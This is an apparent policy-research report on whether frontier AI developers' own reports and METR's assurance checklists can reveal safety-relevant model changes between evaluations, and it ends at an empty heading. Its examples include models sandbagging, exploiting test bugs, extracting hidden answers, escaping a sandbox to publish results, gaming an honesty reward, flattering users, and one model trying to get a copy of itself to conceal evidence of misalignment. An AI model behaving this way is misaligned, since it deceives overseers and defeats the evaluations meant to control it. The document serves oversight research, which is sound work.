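# Can developers' own reports reveal safety-relevant changes in frontier AI models between evaluations?

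## What counts as a safety-relevant change between evaluations, and how would a developer report it?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets the boundary at models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers, the companies that train and operate these models, test them for dangerous abilities before release and sometimes let outside evaluators test them too. A test might measure how much the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it can carry out a cyberattack with little human direction. Each test produces a finding about the model's safety on a certain date.

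Developers keep changing their models after that date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". The evaluation interval, the time until the next evaluation, can last for months, and during it outsiders rely largely on what the developer tells them. A material safety change is a change, or a newly found fact, that could alter the conclusion of the last evaluation. A clean report is a developer's report that no such change has occurred.

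### What an evaluation covers

The core of an AI system is its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints from the same run can differ a lot in ability. Training may also continue after the first release. The developer can fine-tune the model on new examples, reward it for solving problems (reinforcement learning), distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it) or quantize it (store the weights at lower numerical precision so the model costs less to run). Each of these steps produces new weights, but the product name may stay the same.

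Users normally interact with a model's weights through a surrounding system. The developer puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's input. Filters, often smaller models called classifiers, scan requests and answers for forbidden material. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send messages, and routing software decides which model handles a given request and at which setting. An evaluation therefore covers one configuration at one time, consisting of a specific checkpoint, prompt, and set of filters and tools. Configuration drift is change in the surrounding system that makes an earlier evaluation out of date.

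### Five kinds of change

A new checkpoint, a round of fine-tuning or a distilled replacement changes the model itself. Changes to the system around the model are easier to overlook, partly because many of them are routine maintenance. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, still has safeguard plans from October 2024 on its policy page. Under these plans, staff would regularly update the filters with data from monitoring, bug bounties and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). If they could not immediately patch a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards), they could adjust the model's prompting in the meantime. These edits are meant to strengthen protection, but they leave in use a configuration that nobody evaluated in that exact form.

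A third kind of change is in who uses the model and with what permissions. Anthropic's plans included tiers of access, under which a vetted partner could use a model with adjusted safeguards. This category also includes internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release; Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such a period, an evaluator cannot judge the strongest model in use by testing the public product.

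The company's procedures and controls can change even if its models do not. An internal control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that several people must authorise access to the model weights. Brundage and colleagues say an audit should examine such governance practices alongside digital systems and computing hardware, because they think risk arises from how all three interact.

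Finally, new evidence about a model can appear even when the model has not changed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since prompting methods and supporting software keep improving. The original test can also be flawed. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers sample many answers and keep the best one. This made the tests weaker than they could have been, though the company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

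### One model over six months

Suppose a developer evaluates a hypothetical model, Larch, on 1 January. Larch can complete 5 of every 100 harmful cyber tasks in the test, and its filter misses 2 of every 100 harmful requests. If the two rates are independent, an attacker succeeds in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of attempts, or 1 in 1,000. The developer accepts at most 5 in 1,000, so the result is acceptable.

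In February one team trains Larch further in programming, and its score on the harmful tasks rises from 5 to 15 in 100. With the January filter, that makes 3 successes in 1,000, which is still within the limit. In March another team installs a cheaper filter that misses 8 requests in 100. With the January model, that makes 4 successes in 1,000, also within the limit. But the new model now runs behind the new filter, and 0.15 × 0.08 gives 12 successes in 1,000, more than twice the limit, so the finding no longer holds. Each team, working from the January figures, could honestly have called its own change immaterial.

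In April, Larch gets a new group of users when the developer lets 300 of its engineers run it as an autonomous coding agent, without the filter and with permission to edit the company's training code. The January evaluation covered outside attackers who send requests through a filter, so its result does not apply to the engineers. The developer would need a separate evaluation of what Larch might do with those permissions and what a malicious employee might do with Larch. It could still truthfully state that "the public product has not changed since March."

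In May the company drops its rule that two people must approve every edit to the filter. None of the figures change, but the company has lost a reason to expect them to stay the same, and perhaps also the record that would show when they changed.

Then in June an outside researcher publishes a better prompting technique. It raises the January checkpoint's score from 5 to 30 in 100, which gives 6 successes in 1,000 even with the original filter, so the January finding was already wrong when the developer issued it.

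### Three forms of self-report

An evaluator who returns on 1 July to check whether the January finding still holds can get several kinds of statement from the developer. A representation is a formal statement that certain facts are true, such as a letter signed by an executive saying that Larch has undergone no material safety change. An internal-control disclosure is the developer's report on whether its procedures exist, work and have changed. An honest one would mention the approval rule that lapsed in May. In an inquiry, the evaluator asks staff what has changed, but does not necessarily test their answers. The evaluator might ask the head of the filter team, who remembers what happened in March.

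A representation commits the company, but only to what the signatory knows. An inquiry can get answers from the people who did the work, but it may leave no one formally accountable for those answers. The control disclosure contains little about Larch itself, but it shows whether the company could have noticed a change.

OpenAI's recent agreements with evaluators show how an evaluator's question can lead to a formal statement from the developer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions. According to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest,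 Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An engineer's answer can therefore direct Apollo's attention immediately, even if Apollo can't publish it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which are grades of confidence, and audits at the lower levels rely even more on the company's word.

Limited disclosures about internal controls already exist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires each periodic Risk Report to describe noteworthy cases in which safeguards changed or departed from the previous report's description, even temporarily, and to explain how they affect the level of risk. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic itself concluded that this and its other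 lapses posed minimal risk.

### How a clean report can be false

A developer can issue a false clean report because it missed the change, noticed it but judged it immaterial, or knew it mattered and withheld it. The report reads the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Penalties for false statements may deter an executive who would otherwise hide the June result. They don't help when the executive has never heard of the March filter; that company needs better logs and monitoring. Neither penalties nor logs would have corrected the two teams that compared their own changes with the January figures. Preventing that error requires someone to review the changes together, or a rule that sets in advance how much change is too much.

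Such a rule is hard to write. Whether a change "could alter the conclusion" depends on how broadly the evaluator worded the conclusion, and Larch's January result could have appeared as a success rate under stated conditions or simply as a statement that Larch was safe to release. Applying the rule can also be circular, because the surest way to learn whether an update has made a model more dangerous is to run the evaluation whose necessity is in doubt. A footnote in OpenAI's framework shows this problem. If OpenAI has found that a model does not cross its "High" capability threshold, a version that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from that model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This default saves a great deal of work on trivial updates, but if OpenAI has not tested the new version, any reason to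 believe that its capability has risen must come from other evidence.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions and validity conditions of each finding and treat the finding as lapsed once a key assumption fails. They would combine periodic deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance with reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. OpenAI takes a related approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". If Larch's finding had been conditional on the filter missing no more than 3 requests in 100, the March swap would have voided it without any debate about materiality. June's prompting technique is harder to provide for, because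 a method that no one has yet invented can hardly be listed as a foreseeable condition.

### What triggers a new assessment

Apart from legal definitions of a modified model, the working answers are in developers' own safety frameworks, which do not agree. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found provisions on the timing or frequency of evaluations in all but three, those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

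Anthropic once used a numerical trigger. From October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with gains in training efficiency) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The earlier limit was three months, which Anthropic said led teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, in force since 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for each model in its scope, and a separate analysis of an individual model in two circumstances. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is triggered by events. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does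 not address. The table compares the two policies across the five kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Separate analysis on public deployment of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed | Testing of every frontier model before external release; testing of incremental updates and distilled models only if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly |
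| The system around it | Account of noteworthy changes to safeguards, generally in the next Risk Report | Testing if a significant change, such as a major new feature, makes the existing report no longer reasonably applicable |
| Users and permissions | Separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Same test of applicability when OpenAI enables fine-tuning or releases weights; testing of internal agents that substantially advance the capability frontier |
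| Procedures and controls | Account of noteworthy deviations in the next Risk Report; outside review of procedural compliance about once a year | Investigation of reported breaches; no listed trigger for retesting |
| New evidence | No separate trigger; evidence goes into the next Risk Report | Reassessment of evaluations as techniques improve; review of safeguards if evidence suggests that they are failing |

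The frameworks are most specific about new and stronger models. Anthropic's process for a weakened filter is to disclose it in a Risk Report, which can be slow. A report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later, so a change made just after the first report's cut-off date could stay out of public view for about seven months. OpenAI follows a similar schedule for the model reports it prepares under European Union rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, OpenAI reconsiders these reports at least every six months and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk.

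Google DeepMind is among the nine developers with provisions on timing. Version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, centres on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if no mitigations were in place. This definition matters for configuration drift because it assumes no mitigations. Larch's February training could therefore move the model past such a level, but the March filter could not, however many requests it missed.

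Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework*. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this. Such a requirement would trigger documentation during training, before there is a finished model to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, with its own alignment tests and monitoring.

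At both Anthropic and OpenAI, people who work for the company decide whether a trigger has been met, and neither policy lets an outside evaluator do so. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for an internal model starts on the day the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, which may be later than the day staff began to use it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, see the decision afterwards, and the Trust can request an external review. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. It also makes recommendations on safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them, under the oversight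 of a board committee.

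## What have outside evaluators asked developers to confirm, and how much rested on the answers?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves when to reassess a model, but both have let METR test models before release and have answered its questions about them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023, twelve of them in partnership with a developer. METR accepts no payment for this work, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, is the clearest published record of what METR asked a developer to confirm.

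### A small step from GPT-5?

In August 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5 for several dangers, two of which it revisited in its November report. One was AI R&D automation, in which AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times faster. The other was rogue replication, in which a system acquires the resources it needs to run without human control and evades shutdown. METR judged both very unlikely for GPT-5 and for any model only incrementally better. It defined an incremental improvement as a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful change in architecture or affordances (the tools and permissions a model has) that affected risk.

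In November METR asked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such an increment. A "yes" would amount to a clean report on the August finding, except that an outsider would issue it. METR admitted that its definition was somewhat circular, because it had to measure the new model's capabilities to learn whether the old finding covered the model. It said it would define future forecasts by calendar time or computing power instead.

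OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) announced one notable change. The model was the company's first trained for compaction, a process that lets a model keep working on a task after it has filled the amount of text it can take in at once. METR ran the model with a simple version of compaction and with OpenAI's own Codex software. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual setup, although the task sets did not match exactly.

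METR mainly measured the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. On 170 tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes, so the gain was about 18%, in line with the pace of earlier models. METR also looked for mistakes that could have hidden a larger gain. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting the runs in which the model had exploited flaws in a test raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes, but neither figure would have changed the conclusion.

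All these figures would be misleading if the model had underperformed on purpose or if OpenAI knew how to get much better work out of it. METR therefore sent OpenAI a "Developer Assurances checklist" and published a summary of the answers.

| What OpenAI told METR | Conclusion it supported | METR's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Training had not made the evaluation misleading | 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, none showing deliberate underperformance |
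| Capabilities fitted the trend in training compute; OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning harder to monitor than METR assumed | The model was probably not far better than earlier ones at underperforming or tampering | An on-trend time horizon |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | METR had not badly underestimated the model | Trials with other software and a larger token budget |
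| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | The model had no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage evidence, safety or security | No direct check of internal use |
| Confidential information about METR's forecasting assumptions | A 20-hour upper limit on the forecast was reasonable | The trend in past models |

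METR stated that it had not independently verified the answers and assumed they were true for the assessment. The checklist took the form of an inquiry. The published answers come close to representations, but the report does not name anyone at OpenAI who vouched for them.

### How much each answer carried

The answer about training pressure mattered most to METR's reading of the transcripts. METR used a GPT-5-based monitor on 51 of them and read the other 30 by hand. The monitor flagged seven runs for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and human reviewers dismissed all seven. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If five of the 51 runs had contained similar reasoning, and the monitor's misses were independent, it would have missed all five only about once in 2,400 times (0.21 to the fifth power). But this calculation assumes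 a sandbagging model writes down what it is doing. If OpenAI had trained the model to leave such thoughts out, the 79% detection rate would no longer apply, and finding no sandbagging in the 81 transcripts would be weak evidence that there was none. METR relied solely on OpenAI's statement that it had not directly trained the model to do this. METR called its evidence on sandbagging weak and said it was less confident than it would like to be.

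METR could do more of its own checking for hidden capability. It let the model use up to 32 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt, its largest budget so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. This made it less likely that more computing time alone would greatly improve the model's performance. But METR could not test techniques it didn't know about, so it depended on OpenAI having shared what it knew of them.

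Outside evaluators can't learn what a company's staff use a model for by testing it through an API, the interface by which outside software sends requests to the model. OpenAI's answer on internal use therefore had no independent confirmation. In its GPT-5 report, METR had assessed the more general risk of AI models sabotaging the developer's work, but in November it left most of that subject out, partly because a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer.

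"No known evidence" is also compatible with a training error that nobody at OpenAI had yet found.

METR sent the checklist on 5 November and received answers to its most critical parts on 10 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that a checkpoint supplied four days earlier was the final one. On 12 November, it warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. Except for those on an early checkpoint, the results in METR's report date from after the warning. OpenAI noticed a fault that could have changed METR's findings and disclosed it before publication, which is good evidence that self-reporting can work during an evaluation. However, METR's published timeline lists no second set of answers after the warning, and METR knew which checkpoint was final only because OpenAI had told it.

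METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, presumably including any based on an unsatisfactory answer to the checklist. METR warned readers not to take the evaluation for "robust formal oversight or accountability".

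### The forecast to April 2026

A developer can use a dangerous model internally before releasing it, so METR also estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It resampled its past measurements many times, each time getting a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models and a plausible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR then assumed the model had existed 60 days before it appeared, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model privately. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which only 1 in 40 exceeded. For April 2026, this was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes.

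A simpler calculation shows the effect of the 60 days. If the horizon doubled every four months, the faster of the two trends METR considered, it would grow from 2.7 hours in mid-November to about 6.4 hours by mid-April. Moving the start back by 60 days gives 9.1 hours. METR's figure is higher still because it comes from near the top of the range of resamples.

METR thought most reasonable versions of the forecast would stay below 20 hours. It argued that models at that level would still fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a video game by playing with it, when those tasks take an expert over 20 hours, and that they would be less reliable in messy real-world settings than on tests. Making researchers ten times faster would probably require nearly full automation of engineering with minimal oversight, because in at least some areas, checking code in detail takes more than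 a tenth of the time needed to write it. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's on-trend models over those six months was very low.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that progress was "on-trend". Resampling past data cannot produce a kind of jump that the data do not contain, and METR said it could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. A fourfold jump on top of the simple projection above would have given about 36 hours, well past the 20-hour limit. OpenAI would have been the first to know of such a jump. METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. Confidential information it received later, which readers cannot examine, made it more confident in the 20-hour limit.

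METR also wrote that it hoped to set up systems with developers for catching breaks in the trend early. The November report describes no such system for the months it covered. If OpenAI had made a breakthrough in January 2026, the forecast would have failed even though OpenAI's answers were true in November. Every assurance about a system that keeps changing has this weakness unless the developer also promises to say when an answer stops being true.

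### From the GPT-5 checklist to Claude Opus 5.5

The checklist was new in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers with increasing METR's confidence that the measured capabilities and monitoring results for GPT-5 were not misleading. Readers had less information than they would in November. Sato explained in a reply on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted further details and specific language about the checklist, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none of the redactions had affected its conclusions.

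Testers of GPT-5 also depended on OpenAI to tell them how close their version was to the one it would release. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested two versions that OpenAI labels "July 13" and "July 26", and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August.

OpenAI gave METR wider access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR could use the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without the usual restrictions) and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to key claims in a questionnaire METR had developed for its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with four developers. METR's post on Sol does not include the answers, so outside readers cannot match them to METR's conclusions, as they can for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

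This time METR did not consider any of its own time-horizon estimates robust, because Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. These estimates can't be used to judge whether the November forecast was sound, even though 11.3 hours is below the 13 hours 25 minutes projected for April.

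METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI R&D. It cited the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In November, METR had used OpenAI's benchmark scores to cross-check a measurement it trusted, but by June its conclusion rested partly on such scores.

METR's conclusion was also narrower than OpenAI's. METR found that Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. Two weeks later, OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that Sol did not reach even the lower "High" threshold. METR did not say in its post whether Sol reached that lower threshold.

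OpenAI also told METR about incidents from internal use, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found these reports somewhat reassuring because they suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked and that OpenAI was willing to share what it found. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade the monitoring. Fewer reported incidents could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it hides its bad behaviour better. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not determine which, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

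In September METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic, again mainly for its effect on AI research. It examined whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had ten business days of API access and used five tasks for its capability testing, including a limited-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Tasks like these provide fairly direct evidence on the first question but much less on the second, which concerns how fast people at Anthropic had been working over the preceding months. An outsider needs the company's records or answers to assess that.

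METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and the summary did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. These limits affect how to read a claim in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which also includes METR's summary. Anthropic reports there that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI, and that external testing was "consistent with this determination". Consistency is a weak standard when the testers can't see the internal measures, and the card's wording could easily suggest stronger support.

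METR's work suggests a growing dependence on developers' answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

METR has also reviewed arguments a developer had already made. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report claimed that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability were no longer informative because its models scored too well, so the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

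Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, reports that five of them had at first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In correspondence with METR, Anthropic then disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 employees thought the chance of the model meeting the threshold was below 50%, some of them only after follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

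Even fifteen clear answers would have given little evidence of whether the risk was very low. "Unlikely" was the lowest option on the form and covered everything under 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and 45% would have ticked the same box. Anthropic told staff in the survey's title and opening line that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, one of the company's AI Safety Levels, and in the key table it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic selectively followed up with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

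METR also doubted that employees can judge this sort of thing well. In its own 2025 experiment, described in that summer's progress report, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools were making them faster. A safety evaluator would worry about the opposite error, underestimating how much AI helps, but the result is still a reason not to base a safety conclusion on such impressions. METR saw a gap in the argument itself as well, because AI that ran all the experiments while humans chose the research direction could speed up progress enormously without meeting Anthropic's test of full automation.

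METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the Risk Report's conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone. It eventually agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was substantially automating any risk-relevant science. Anthropic's further answers, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped, but METR still thought outside evidence was necessary. So the conclusion was probably right in February, but the published evidence for it was inadequate, and outsiders obtained much of the better evidence only after release.

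Months of public use can't fill such a gap for a model that stays inside the company. The review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. If Anthropic had made the same argument about Mythos Preview during its weeks of internal use, based on a similar survey, METR could not have cited a lack of public reports.

METR's review was good at finding weaknesses in the material Anthropic handed over, such as a summary that did not match the responses or a question too coarse for its purpose. The miscount came to light because Anthropic answered a question candidly. If Anthropic had left out a seventeenth respondent, METR would have had no comparable way to find out. In March, METR (2026) had published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. For that earlier review, METR went further into the company's material, reading an unredacted version of the report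 and asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions.

The review was slow given how quickly models can change. METR began work on 6 March, sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March and finished on 27 April. It wrote one version about the report as it stood and another that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of Anthropic's August Risk Report when the company published it.

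## Do developers notice safety-relevant changes in their own models?

METR's checklist and Anthropic's staff survey could only reveal what people at the two companies already knew. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each publicly explained how they missed a change or a fault, often with enough dates to work out how long it took someone to notice. That length of time depends on what counts as noticing, because an engineer may see something odd in a log weeks before anyone finds the cause, and someone with authority over the model may hear of it even later.

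### Updates to released products

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI treats as a safety concern because many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

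In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Similarly, in the hypothetical Larch example, two updates were each within the limit but together exceeded it.

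Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) and an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version, and both looked good. None of the deployment evaluations tracked flattery, and an A/B test that counts users' approval may well reward it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched. The three days are therefore counted from the rollout and leave out this earlier, weaker warning, which OpenAI misjudged.

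Anthropic took longer to find a set of faults in August 2025. On 5 August, its routing software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in much more text at once. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the error at first affected about 0.8% of requests. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. By then, engineers had deployed two more faulty changes, on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine adjustment to server loads sent far more traffic to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing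 error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

On 2 September, Anthropic removed the fault that inserted foreign characters, and on 4 September it deployed a fix for the routing error, 30 days after that error began. The company's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models on 12 September.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial deployments to small groups. These missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its test scores barely change. The low initial error rate probably also made the problem harder to detect. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a check of 100 independent requests would have included no misrouted ones about 45% of the time (0.992^100), and a misrouted request could still have produced a decent answer. Privacy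 rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

Anthropic's account describes a loss of quality, and nothing in it suggests that the faults made Claude more dangerous. But a similar routing error could cause requests to bypass a safeguard. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 at the end of August might also have measured degraded performance, and so underestimated what the model could do when working as intended.

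The change to xAI's chatbot Grok came to light much faster because its effects were obvious. According to a company statement quoted by Gizmodo, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt for Grok's replies to posts on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and that users posted examples. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that xAI explained them late the following day.

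In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that someone had circumvented its internal code review process for prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. If an evaluator had asked in April whether prompt changes required review, xAI could truthfully have said yes.

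### Behaviour that appeared before release

During internal deployment, outside users can't report problems, so the developer depends almost entirely on its own monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work alone for very long periods. In limited internal use, staff saw some behaviour that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. When earlier models met a restriction in their sandbox (an isolated computing environment), they would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way round. In one case, it was told to post a task's result only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour getting out of its sandbox and published the result on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions required. In another, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions through steps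 that could each look acceptable in isolation.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring and later restored limited access. It credits the discovery to the deployment being small and closely watched, which seems fair. However, it does not say when the first unwanted action happened or when it first noticed one, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long detection took.

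Training can change a model's behaviour within days, and developers catch some of these changes quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits.

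Anthropic separately found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations, and in April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false positives.

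Such an accident could undermine an answer like OpenAI's on METR's checklist, that it had put no direct training pressure on its model to hide misaligned reasoning. The person answering would have to know how the training was meant to work and whether a configuration error had changed it. Anthropic would have to re-examine any safety claim that relied on the written reasoning of a model from one of the affected runs.

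### Ten weeks before OpenAI made the connection

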